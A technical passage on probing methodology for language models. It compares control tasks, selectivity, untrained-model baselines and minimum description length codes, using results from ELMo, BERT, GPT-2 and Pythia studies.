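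A probe can have very low selectivity without overfitting, which would show up as a much lower score on held-out data than on training data. The one-layer MLP scores 92.8% on the control task even on new sentences, because most of the words in them also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang warn that regularising a probe until its training and test scores agree, as researchers usually do, isn't enough to make it selective.

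They also contrast their control with the older practice of giving every example its own random label. That practice measures how much a network can memorise from its training set, but no classifier could predict such labels for new examples. In a control task, the random labels stay the same from one sentence to the next, so a probe can learn them.

Another established check is to run the probe on a model with random weights while keeping the real labels, which a control task replaces. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used this baseline for recurrent networks with two layers on top of the word vectors. The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, trained on either the whole treebank training set or a small sample of it. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy, in percent, for an untrained network and a language model trained on 63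 million sentences.

| Network | Probe's training data | Word vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | All | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Language model | All | 90.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Untrained | 1% | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| Language model | 1% | 89.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |

The untrained network comes within about three points of the trained one with all the data, but with 1% of the data even its best layer is more than 15 points behind. All its layers then score below the 81.8% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag.

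Like the probe's size, the amount of data used to train it can change the shape of a layer curve, including where it peaks. When the probe is trained on all the data, accuracy in the untrained network peaks at layer 1, even though the network has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman note that the first layer also beats the second in most of their trained models, and suggest that the architecture may be responsible. When the probe is trained on 1% of the data, accuracy in the untrained network is highest at the word vectors and falls with each layer above them.

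Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words from the untrained network's vectors and memorising which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict which of about a thousand fairly common words appeared a fixed number of positions away. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks' advantage on parts of speech therefore can't come from making neighbouring words easier to identify.

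A word-based control task would not detect memorisation of word combinations. The task's labels don't depend on neighbouring words, so it measures only how well a probe can memorise one label per word. A probe could therefore have high selectivity even if part of its accuracy came from memorised combinations.

### Can only the probe learn the control task?

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks, by construction, "can only be learned by the probe itself". This is true of the pairing of words with labels, because the labels were drawn after the model was trained. But the probe also has to recognise each word from its vector, so control accuracy reflects both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can identify words at that layer. Hewitt and Liang warn that memorising is easier from some layers than from others. This difference is why selectivity can rank ELMo's two layers differently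 from accuracy.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the premise directly. They compared three ways of extracting parts of speech from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model: an MLP probe on a learned mixture of all the layers, a linear probe on the last layer, and prompting, which uses no separate classifier. In prompting, the model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text so that the model's next-token prediction gives the tag. They ran all three methods on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

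| Method | Real task, trained (%) | Real task, untrained (%) | Control task, trained (%) | Selectivity, trained | Control task, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting ranks best when the probes are tested on an untrained model. It scores 13.1% on the real task there, barely above the 12.6% from always naming the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But it ranks last by selectivity. The linear probe ranks above the MLP on both tests.

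Li and colleagues explain the conflict by questioning the premise that only the probe can learn the control task. When they switched to the untrained model, control accuracy fell for all three methods, including from 69.6% to 45.7% for the MLP and from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting. If only the probe could learn the task, accuracy would not depend on which model the vectors came from.

This is good evidence that control accuracy depends on the representation, but it doesn't establish that prompting is the most selective method. A learned prefix that gets 74.5% of random word labels right has clearly memorised many of them. Its failure on the untrained model may only mean that a prefix can't steer a network with random weights, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in such a network interferes with learning. The other two probes differ in the layers they received as well as in capacity, so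 comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

The untrained model's random weights made a word's random label harder to learn here, whereas in Zhang and Bowman's experiment random weights made neighbouring words easier to identify. The two experiments used different networks, tasks and training, so there may be no general rule about whether an untrained model helps a probe to memorise.

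### Selectivity in bits

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend control tasks on theoretical grounds. A probe's expected loss, H(Y | R) + D, can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well and its error D is small. Pimentel and colleagues had rejected that distinction. Zhu and Rudzicz then measure selectivity with losses instead of accuracies. If C is the control label and D_C the probe's error in fitting it, the difference is

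control loss − real loss = [H(C | R) + D_C] − [H(Y | R) + D]

They assume that the control label is independent of the representation, so H(C | R) equals H(C), a constant. Apart from the two fitting errors, the difference then tracks the mutual information between the representation and the real label.

But if that were so, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2%. Once the labels are drawn, they are a function of the word. If the vector identifies the word, it also determines the label, and H(C | R) is zero. What remains is

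control loss − real loss = D_C − D − H(Y | R)

If every layer preserves the information about the real label, H(Y | R) is the same at every layer. Selectivity in bits then varies between layers only with D_C − D, which is how much worse the probe fits the random labels than the real ones. Selectivity therefore measures how easily a particular probe can extract the property, compared with an arbitrary labelling of the same words. This can be useful, but it isn't an estimate of mutual information.

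Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with a criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, which keeps the real labels and replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word. Across more than 10,000 probe settings on English, French and Spanish parts of speech, the two criteria had weak rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 (1 would be perfect agreement), so a setting that looks good by one criterion may well look poor by the other. Zhu and Rudzicz report close agreement and call these correlations high because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18.

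### When the word determines the answer

Real tasks also depend on word identity to some extent. Zhang and Bowman report that giving every word in the treebank its most frequent tag is right 89.9% of the time, so most of the real part-of-speech task could be done by lookup, like the control task. A linear probe does much better on the real tags because words with the same tag tend to have similar vectors, which lets the probe treat them as a group. High selectivity is a sign of this similarity, and vectors that ignore context could also be selective.

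In the extreme case, the word alone determines the property completely or almost completely. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a word's lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). For the control, they gave each word form a random label. With linear probes on BERT Base in English, lexeme accuracy fell from 86% at the input to 51% at the last layer, while selectivity stayed between 9 and 13 points. Inflection accuracy was above 93% at every layer, and selectivity was between 35 and 61 points.

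One would expect low lexeme selectivity from this task whatever the model does, because the word form determines both the lexeme and the random label. A probe that can memorise the whole vocabulary will do well on both, so selectivity would be near zero even if the model represented every lexeme perfectly cleanly. Li and Subramani instead take the low selectivity to mean that the probe's early success comes mostly from surface correlations. They also note that lexeme selectivity may differ from inflection selectivity because there are far more lexemes than inflectional categories to choose from.

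The real and control tasks differ only where several forms share a lexeme. "Walk" and "walked" have the same lexeme but unrelated control labels, so a representation that places them close together makes the real task easier. Chinese words hardly change form, which removes most of this difference. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes identified between 67% and 91% of Chinese lexemes at the five depths that Li and Subramani list, but selectivity was within 0.3 points of zero at all five.

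A larger probe makes the problem worse. Halfway up BERT Base, an MLP with 64 hidden units identified 81% of the English lexemes, compared with 67% for a linear probe, but its selectivity was 7 points, compared with 13. A researcher could check whether a layer groups the forms of a lexeme together by testing the probe on forms absent from its training data. A probe that has learned "walk" might then recognise "walked", but it could only guess the control task's random label for "walked".

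## How selectivity changes the ranking of layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. When Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks, the second layer was more selective. They also included an untrained baseline that passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights.

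They report accuracy and selectivity. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracy, which shows where the differences in selectivity come from. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Task | Probe | Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Part of speech | Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
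| Part of speech | Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Part of speech | MLP | Untrained | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP | ELMo layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | Untrained | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | ELMo layer 1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | ELMo layer 2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
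| Dependencies | MLP | Untrained | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
| Dependencies | MLP | ELMo layer 1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| Dependencies | MLP | ELMo layer 2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

### Where the second layer's lead comes from

With the linear probe on parts of speech, layer 1 is best by accuracy and layer 2 is best by selectivity. The change from layer 1 to layer 2 splits into two parts:

change in selectivity = change in real accuracy − change in control accuracy

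= (96.6 − 97.2) − (65.2 − 71.2)

= −0.6 + 6.0 = 5.4 points

The probe does slightly worse on the real tags at layer 2 and much worse on the random ones, so layer 2's whole lead in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the control task. The MLP probe gives a similar result. Its accuracy at layer 2 is 0.3 points lower on the real tags and 4.6 points lower on the random ones, which gives layer 2 a lead of 4.3 points in selectivity.

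On dependencies, the two parts nearly cancel for the bilinear probe: −5.2 + 4.7 = −0.5 points. Layer 1 stays ahead on both accuracy and selectivity, although Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective with every probe. Half a point is too small a difference to show which layer is more selective, since the same bilinear probe on layer 1 has an accuracy of 89.0 instead of 89.7 elsewhere in the paper. With the MLP, the change is −3.0 + 5.4 = 2.4 points, so layer 2 is more selective. Whether selectivity changes the ranking of the two layers on this task depends on the probe.

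The table also shows, on a small scale, how a powerful probe can flatten a curve. On parts of speech, accuracy on the real task varies across the three representations by 0.9 points with the linear probe and by 0.3 points with the MLP. On dependencies, the spread is 9.8 points with the simpler probe and 6.0 with the MLP. The MLP helps most where the simpler probe does worst. For dependencies, it adds 6.6 points on the untrained network, 5.0 on layer 2 and only 2.8 on layer 1.

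This flattening can change a ranking too. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer scores 0.3 points above the untrained network on parts of speech, but with the MLP it scores 0.1 points below. Someone who had only the MLP's accuracies might conclude that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. The MLP's selectivity is 8.8 points for ELMo's second layer and 1.6 for the untrained network, and almost all of that difference again comes from the control task.

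### When a control can move the peak

Write A for real accuracy, C for control accuracy and S for selectivity, so that S = A − C at every layer. Suppose layer i is more accurate than layer j. Layer j has the higher selectivity only if

C at layer i − C at layer j > A at layer i − A at layer j

Control accuracy has to fall by more than real accuracy. In ELMo, the linear probe meets this condition on parts of speech, where control accuracy falls by 6.0 points and real accuracy by 0.6. The bilinear probe just misses it on dependencies, with falls of 4.7 and 5.2 points.

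If control accuracy is the same at every layer, selectivity is the original accuracy curve moved down by a constant, with the same peak layer and the same largest gain. The onset layer also stays the same if the researcher lowers the threshold by that constant. Subtracting a control can therefore move the peak only if control accuracy varies with depth, so the control curve is the first thing to check when the peak moves.

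A hypothetical model shows how control-task accuracy that changes across layers can mislead. Suppose each word's vector has two parts. One holds the word's part of speech, which every layer passes on unchanged. The other identifies the word, and each layer blurs it a little more. A linear probe for part of speech uses the first part, so it is equally accurate at every layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
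|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy (%) | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Control accuracy (%) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Selectivity (points) | 7 | 17 | 27 | 37 | 47 |

Selectivity for part of speech rises to a peak at layer 5 only because the model's representations gradually lose information about word identity. No layer changes the part-of-speech information, although the curve makes it seem to emerge steadily and a threshold of 30 points puts its onset at layer 4.

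A different model could produce the same numbers. At its first layer, the probe might work out the tag from the word's identity and a little information about its neighbours. Later layers might compute the tag themselves and discard the word's identity. In this model, the tag does become more explicit with depth. Real accuracy is 97% at every layer in both models and control accuracy falls equally, so we can't distinguish the models by their selectivity.

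### Two readings of ELMo's second layer

Hewitt and Liang's explanation of their result resembles the second of these models. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech when a probe can combine it with other clues, and layer 1 is closer to the word vectors. Probes on layer 1 may therefore score higher because they can identify the word more easily. If so, layer 2 arguably encodes part of speech better, since a probe on it is almost as accurate while relying less on word identity.

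Alternatively, layer 2 may simply encode word identity more weakly than layer 1. It might encode part of speech no better than layer 1 does, or even slightly worse, as the accuracies suggest.

The disagreement is about why real accuracy fell so little. Moving to layer 2 lowers the linear probe's accuracy by 6.0 points on the control task but only 0.6 on the real one. Either layer 2 adds something that makes up for the lost word identity, or the real task never required that much detail about the word. Only the first possibility implies a better encoding.

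The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the control task requires a probe to distinguish each word type from thousands of others. Tagging a word often requires only rough information about it, such as that it is usually a noun. A layer that made "table" and "chair" hard to tell apart would therefore lower control accuracy without lowering tagging accuracy. This might happen because the layer groups nouns together, which would help tagging, or because it groups words by topic, which would not.

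A linear probe on layer 2 gets 65.2% of the random labels right and an MLP gets 88.2%, so the layer still holds plenty of information about word identity for a probe to use. This weakens an argument Hewitt and Liang make when comparing layer 2 with the untrained network. They argue that probes on layer 2 cannot rely on word identity in the same way, so they must rely on properties that emerged in training.

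The control task therefore gives a reason to doubt that layer 1 is better at parts of speech, but it doesn't establish that layer 2 is better. Hewitt and Liang leave the ranking open. Answering the question requires a different measurement, such as giving the probe the word's identity at every layer and measuring what the layer adds.

### Random word labels over the course of training

ELMo's control accuracy falls with depth, but accuracy on a word-based control can also be nearly flat when it is plotted against something other than layers. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve properties through the training of two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained linear probes on every layer at 19 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from training step 1 to 143,000. For the seven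 properties with discrete labels, they used Hewitt and Liang's word-based control.

The control scores barely changed during training, so for several properties, including part of speech and the type of a named entity, the selectivity curve is almost the raw curve shifted vertically. The steepest rise should therefore come at about the same time on both curves. Wang and colleagues checked this by looking at whether the steepest rise came before or after an event in a separate measure based on the model's gradients. Switching from selectivity to raw scores changed the order of the two events for only one property in each model.

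These curves show change over training, and each point is the median over all layers at one checkpoint. The control could therefore look flat here even if it falls steeply from the first layer to the last. Comparing layers still requires plotting the control against depth.

Two of the properties had negative selectivity at every checkpoint in both models: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Wang and colleagues explain that the control only requires identifying the word, which a linear probe can do easily, whereas the real labels depend more on context. Negative selectivity here means that the real task is harder for the probe than the random one, not that the model lacks the property. In the ELMo experiment, the MLP on the untrained network had a selectivity of −9.0 on dependencies but still found the right word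 86.5% of the time.

The selectivity of both properties rose steadily during training, even while it was below zero. Wang and colleagues could therefore still identify when it rose most steeply, though they advise interpreting such cases conservatively.

### Shuffled labels

A researcher can also shuffle the real labels among the examples. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer networks on tasks with exact rules. In the parity task, the network receives a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In two others, it reports the current nesting depth in a string of brackets or the running result of a series of permutations. For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. This keeps any connection between labels and positions, such as nesting being shallow at the start of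 a string, but removes the connection between labels and content.

On all three tasks, mean control accuracy stayed within a quarter of a point of the accuracy expected from position alone, and it showed no pattern across layers. This is because the labels for a test sequence come from an unrelated sequence.

By the rule above, such a control can't move the peak. In Jiang's transformers, a linear probe's average accuracy on parity is about 55%, 70%, 83% and 100% at the four layers. Subtracting a control of 50% leaves 5, 20, 33 and 50 points, which is the same curve shifted down by 50 points. This control is useful for checking that the probe isn't exploiting position, but it doesn't measure how well a probe can memorise words. Clearly negative selectivity would mean the probe does worse on the real labels than position alone would allow, which suggests that training failed.

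Shuffling can still produce a control score that rises or falls across layers when the probe predicts a number. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten language models for 58 features of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. They used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on unseen words. For the control, they shuffled each feature's values among the words.

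They scored the probes with R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The shuffled controls scored between −0.58 and −0.01, because a probe that fits random values in training makes predictions that only add error on new words. Subtracting a negative control makes selectivity larger than the real score, so a positive selectivity doesn't guarantee that the probe has found anything. For example, a probe with a real R² of −0.05 and a control of −0.20 would have a selectivity of +0.15, despite doing worse than always predicting the average.

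The same arithmetic can change the best layer. Take two invented layers:

| | Real R² | Control R² | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Late layer | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

The late layer predicts the feature better, but the middle layer wins on selectivity because the probe overfits the shuffled values more badly there.

Tikhomirova and Wulff found something like this in real models. Half of their models are encoders, which, like BERT, let each token attend to the text on both sides. For each model and feature, they found the best layer by raw R² and by selectivity. In the encoders, 29.66% of the best layers by raw R² were in the last fifth of the layers, compared with only 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity. These two shares would have been identical if the control had been constant across layers.

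A late layer with the highest raw R² can lose by selectivity only if its control score is higher, meaning closer to zero, than that of the layer with the highest selectivity. In those cases, selectivity penalised the late layer because its probe overfitted random values less, which has nothing to do with whether the layer encodes concreteness or pleasantness.

In the five decoder-only models, the last fifth of the layers contained 0.52% of the best layers by raw R² and 0.86% by selectivity, so the choice of measure hardly mattered. Tikhomirova and Wulff's conclusion that the last layers are a poor place to look for these features is therefore well supported for decoders. For encoders, it depends much more on the measure, since the late layers fall short of the best layer by an average of 0.027 by raw R² and 0.054 by selectivity. Because the probes were tested on new words, raw R² already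 excludes any benefit from memorising individual words, and it seems the safer basis for comparing these layers.

### Labels tied to position

Researchers sometimes worry that a probe relies on a token's position rather than its word type. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the vectors a model computes while writing out its reasoning. They copied one such vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector.

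Vectors from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by identifying each vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For the "origin" control, they gave all vectors at the same position one random label, to measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions. For the "within-position" control, they shuffled the real outcomes among the vectors at each position, to measure how well a probe can do using only the true success rate at each position. The second control is closer to the shortcut they were worried about.

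The tests covered 25 reasoning tasks at three late layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are averages of AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen successful vector above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Layer | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity (origin) | Selectivity (within-position) |
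|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27 | 0.819 | 0.625 | 0.551 | 0.194 | 0.267 |
| Llama | 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Llama | 31 | 0.838 | 0.620 | 0.552 | 0.218 | 0.286 |
| Qwen | 23 | 0.795 | 0.601 | 0.534 | 0.194 | 0.261 |
| Qwen | 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |
| Qwen | 27 | 0.794 | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.192 | 0.264 |

Both controls are nearly flat over these layers, though three neighbouring late layers are too few to show a trend across the whole network. Even so, the choice of control changes which layer nominally ranks first. In Llama, layer 31 is best by raw score and within-position selectivity, while layer 29 is best by origin selectivity. The two layers' raw scores differ by only 0.002, so a difference of 0.005 in the origin control is enough to reverse their order. In Qwen, the within-position control moves the peak from layer 25 to layer 27 in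 the same way.

These reversals are too small to be meaningful. Mehrafarin and Konstas found no significant difference between any two of the Qwen layers, and only a slight advantage for Llama's layer 31 over layer 29. The only clear difference is that Llama's layer 27 does worse than the other two, in the raw scores and in both kinds of selectivity.

At the middle of the three layers, only one of the 50 combinations of model and task had negative selectivity. This was Qwen on questions about cause and effect, where the probe scored 0.524 on the real labels and had a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control. The explanation differs from the one for dependency depth. The probe was barely better than guessing, and its score varied between test folds with a standard deviation of 0.053, so its selectivity is indistinguishable from zero.

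## Description length as a measure of probing effort

Selectivity subtracts one accuracy from another, whereas *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Codelength increases with both the effort needed to learn the probe and the errors the probe still makes. If a layer has a short codelength, a probe can learn the property from it accurately and with little effort.

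### Labels as a message

Alice has the representation and label of every word in a dataset. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The researcher calculates how long the message would be without actually sending it.

If Alice treats all K labels as equally likely, each one takes log₂ K bits. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data has 950,028 training tokens and 45 tags, so this uniform code is about 5.2 million bits long.

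Alice can use fewer bits on average if she and Bob agree on how likely each label is. Suppose there are four tags with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and she sends them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one ends. The average codeword length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for the uniform code, and each codeword's length is exactly −log₂ of its tag's probability.

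This relationship holds in general. By Kraft's inequality, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses to explain codelengths, the values of 2^(−length) for all codewords in such a code add up to at most 1. These values therefore behave like probabilities, and a shorter codeword for one label requires longer ones for other labels. Conversely, any set of probabilities gives a code with lengths of −log₂ p, apart from rounding. If Alice encodes the whole sequence together, rounding adds at most one bit in total.

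A probe supplies a probability for each label at each token. The cost of sending all the labels is then

L(labels) = sum over i of −log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the representation of token i and yᵢ is its label. Each term is the cross-entropy loss on one example, so reducing a probe's loss is the same thing as shortening the message.

### Why the probe has a cost

Bob can only decode the message if he has the same probe, which Alice trained on labels he hasn't seen. If the description length didn't count the bits needed to send the probe, Alice could train it to memorise every label. Sending the labels would then take no additional bits, because the probe would already contain them.

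Even if Alice and Bob agree on a probe family in advance, they still need a procedure that accounts for which probe Alice uses. Kraft's inequality applies to one probability distribution at a time, so a family of probes doesn't determine a code.

Description length separates real labels from random ones. If nouns have similar vectors, a short rule covers thousands of them, but random tags have no such rule. Just listing random tags for 10,000 word types takes about 55,000 bits if the 45 tags are equally likely.

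### The variational code

Sending the probe's weights before the labels would solve this, but it takes far too many bits with an ordinary neural network. Voita and Titov's default probe has 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, more than twelve times as many as the uniform code needs for the labels.

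The variational code saves bits by describing each weight only as precisely as necessary:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights, before she uses the labels.
2. Alice trains a second distribution β, which gives a range of suitable values for each weight instead of a single number.
3. The codelength is the cost of describing β given α, plus the average cost of the labels when the weights θ come from β.

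L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + average over θ from β of [sum over i of −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ (β(θ)/α(θ)) for weights θ drawn from β. It is zero if β is the same as the prior α. For example, if the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a normal β with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 gives a KL of 3.3 bits. Narrowing β's standard deviation to 0.01 raises the KL to 6.6 bits. Training minimises the whole sum, so extra precision is only worthwhile if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the KL term.

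(It may seem odd that Alice can send random weights so cheaply. The justification, known as the bits-back argument, is that she can use bits from some other message to make the random choices. Bob can recover those bits afterwards, so they don't count towards the cost.)

Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights near zero, which lets training remove units the probe doesn't need.

### The online code

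The online code avoids sending weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure. They then work through the data in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both of them train a probe on that block. They have the same data and the same procedure, so they get the same probe.
3. Alice uses this probe to send the next block.
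4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K + sum over j from 1 to S − 1 of [sum over i from t_j + 1 to t_(j+1) of −log₂ p_j(yᵢ | rᵢ)]

where p_j is the probe trained on the first t_j examples. Every probe predicts only labels that it hasn't trained on, so memorising earlier ones helps only if that carries over to later examples. Slow learning shows up as a high cost in the early blocks.

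An invented example has 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. Encoding the first block takes one bit per label at any layer.

| Block | Number of labels | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |
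| Total | 1,000 | | 270 | | 470 |

A probe trained on 500 labels has a loss of 0.1 bits at both layer A and layer B, so an ordinary layer curve would show no difference between them. But the probe on layer A already does well after 100 labels, while the probe on layer B has learned very little by then. The online code is therefore 200 bits longer for layer B.

The total still includes the final loss. Voita and Titov separate this from the effort of learning the probe by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels with a probe trained on all the data. If that probe's loss is also 0.1 bits per label, encoding the labels would take 100 bits. This leaves 170 bits for learning the probe at layer A and 370 at layer B. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a similar difference using the final model's loss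 on new data to measure what a language model absorbs during fine-tuning. They stress that the result depends on the training algorithm and that the order of the examples adds noise.

The measured effort also depends on the choice of blocks. If the first block had contained 500 labels, both layers would have needed 500 + 50 = 550 bits, and the difference in effort would have disappeared. Voita and Titov's first block is only 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which applies description length to explanations of model outputs, starts by training its probe on 10% of the data. On the part-of-speech data, sending 10% of the labels with the uniform code would take about 522,000 bits, several times the length of Voita and Titov's entire online code for any of ELMo's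 layers.

### ELMo in kilobits

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the same data and random-tag control, using the two-layer MLP at its default settings. They also included layer 0, the word vectors that don't depend on context. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
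|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags, at 85 kilobits. That is about 0.09 bits per label, or around a sixtieth of the length of the uniform code. Layer 2's code is 21% longer, although accuracy at that layer is only 0.2 points lower.

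The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. The table gives the number of inputs, first-layer units and second-layer units that remained after training. I calculated the approximate number of weights from these counts, excluding bias terms.

| Layer | Real task | Weights | Control task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406-33-49 | 17,000 | 427-214-137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | 664-55-35 | 40,000 | 824-272-260 | 307,000 |
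| 2 | 750-75-41 | 61,000 | 815-308-481 | 421,000 |

At every layer, a probe trained on the control task ends up with about seven times as many weights as one trained on the real task. Hewitt and Liang had to try various sizes to find that a small hidden layer is enough for real tags, whereas here training itself produces the small probe.

Codelengths are harder to compare across layers, because a long code can mean either that a property is hard to learn or that a probe quickly learns the little there is and still makes many mistakes. Calling codelength "effort" suggests only the first. Layer 0 is an example of the second, with the smallest probe for the real task but the longest code. A small probe learns what it can from the word vectors, but they don't show which tag an ambiguous word has in its sentence, so the remaining errors add many bits to the code. A layer curve in bits is easier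 to interpret if the researcher plots the bits that encode the probe separately from the bits that encode the labels, as Voita and Titov do for these layers.

### Random seeds and probe sizes

Codelength varies less than accuracy when the probe's random seed changes. With one seed, accuracy is 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it is 97.38% and 97.48%, so the most accurate layer changes from 1 to 2. In both cases, the difference between the layers is fewer than 100 of the 56,684 test tokens. Over five seeds, the layers' codelengths stay well apart.

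Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. These are the ranges, in kilobits:

| Layer | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159–163 | 254–336 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 82–85 | 468–648 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 99–103 | 611–875 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

The codes for the real task hardly change in length across the ten settings, and the order of the layers is the same in all of them. The codes for the control task vary much more and are generally longest for the smallest probes, which have too few units to store so many arbitrary tags.

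On the real task, accuracy ranks the layers in the same order as codelength in all ten settings, with 97.5–97.8% at layer 1, 97.0–97.3% at layer 2 and 93.5–93.7% at layer 0. Voita and Titov say that accuracy, unlike codelength, can change greatly with the settings, but the instability they found is in how real accuracy compares with control accuracy. For ranking these three layers, codelength's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the seed.

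### Whether to subtract the control

Voita and Titov's result seems to contradict Hewitt and Liang's finding that layer 2 is more selective for parts of speech. But the two papers' data agree once we treat the codelengths in the same way. Subtracting the real code from the control code, or dividing the control code by the real one, gives the following (variational code, default settings):

| Layer | Control minus real (kilobits) | Control divided by real |
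|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 385 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 509 | 5.9 |

Layer 2 now comes first on both measures, in all ten probe settings and with both the variational and online codes. As with accuracy, the reversal comes from the control task, where moving from layer 1 to layer 2 adds 142 kilobits to the code, compared with 18 for the real task.

Using codelength does not resolve the disagreement over whether to subtract a control. The codelength for the real tags measures how hard it is to learn parts of speech from a layer, while the difference between the control and real codelengths measures how much easier that is than learning arbitrary tags for the same words. Voita and Titov use the control only to check that codelength can distinguish a real task from a random one, and do not subtract it.

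I think layers shouldn't be compared by the difference in code length between the control task and the real task. Like selectivity, this difference can grow just because individual words become harder to identify. The code length for the real task alone is also flawed, because it gets shorter if a probe can easily identify each word and learn its usual tag. Neither measure separates a layer's information about the word from its information about the sentence.

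### Is accuracy wrong at layer 0?

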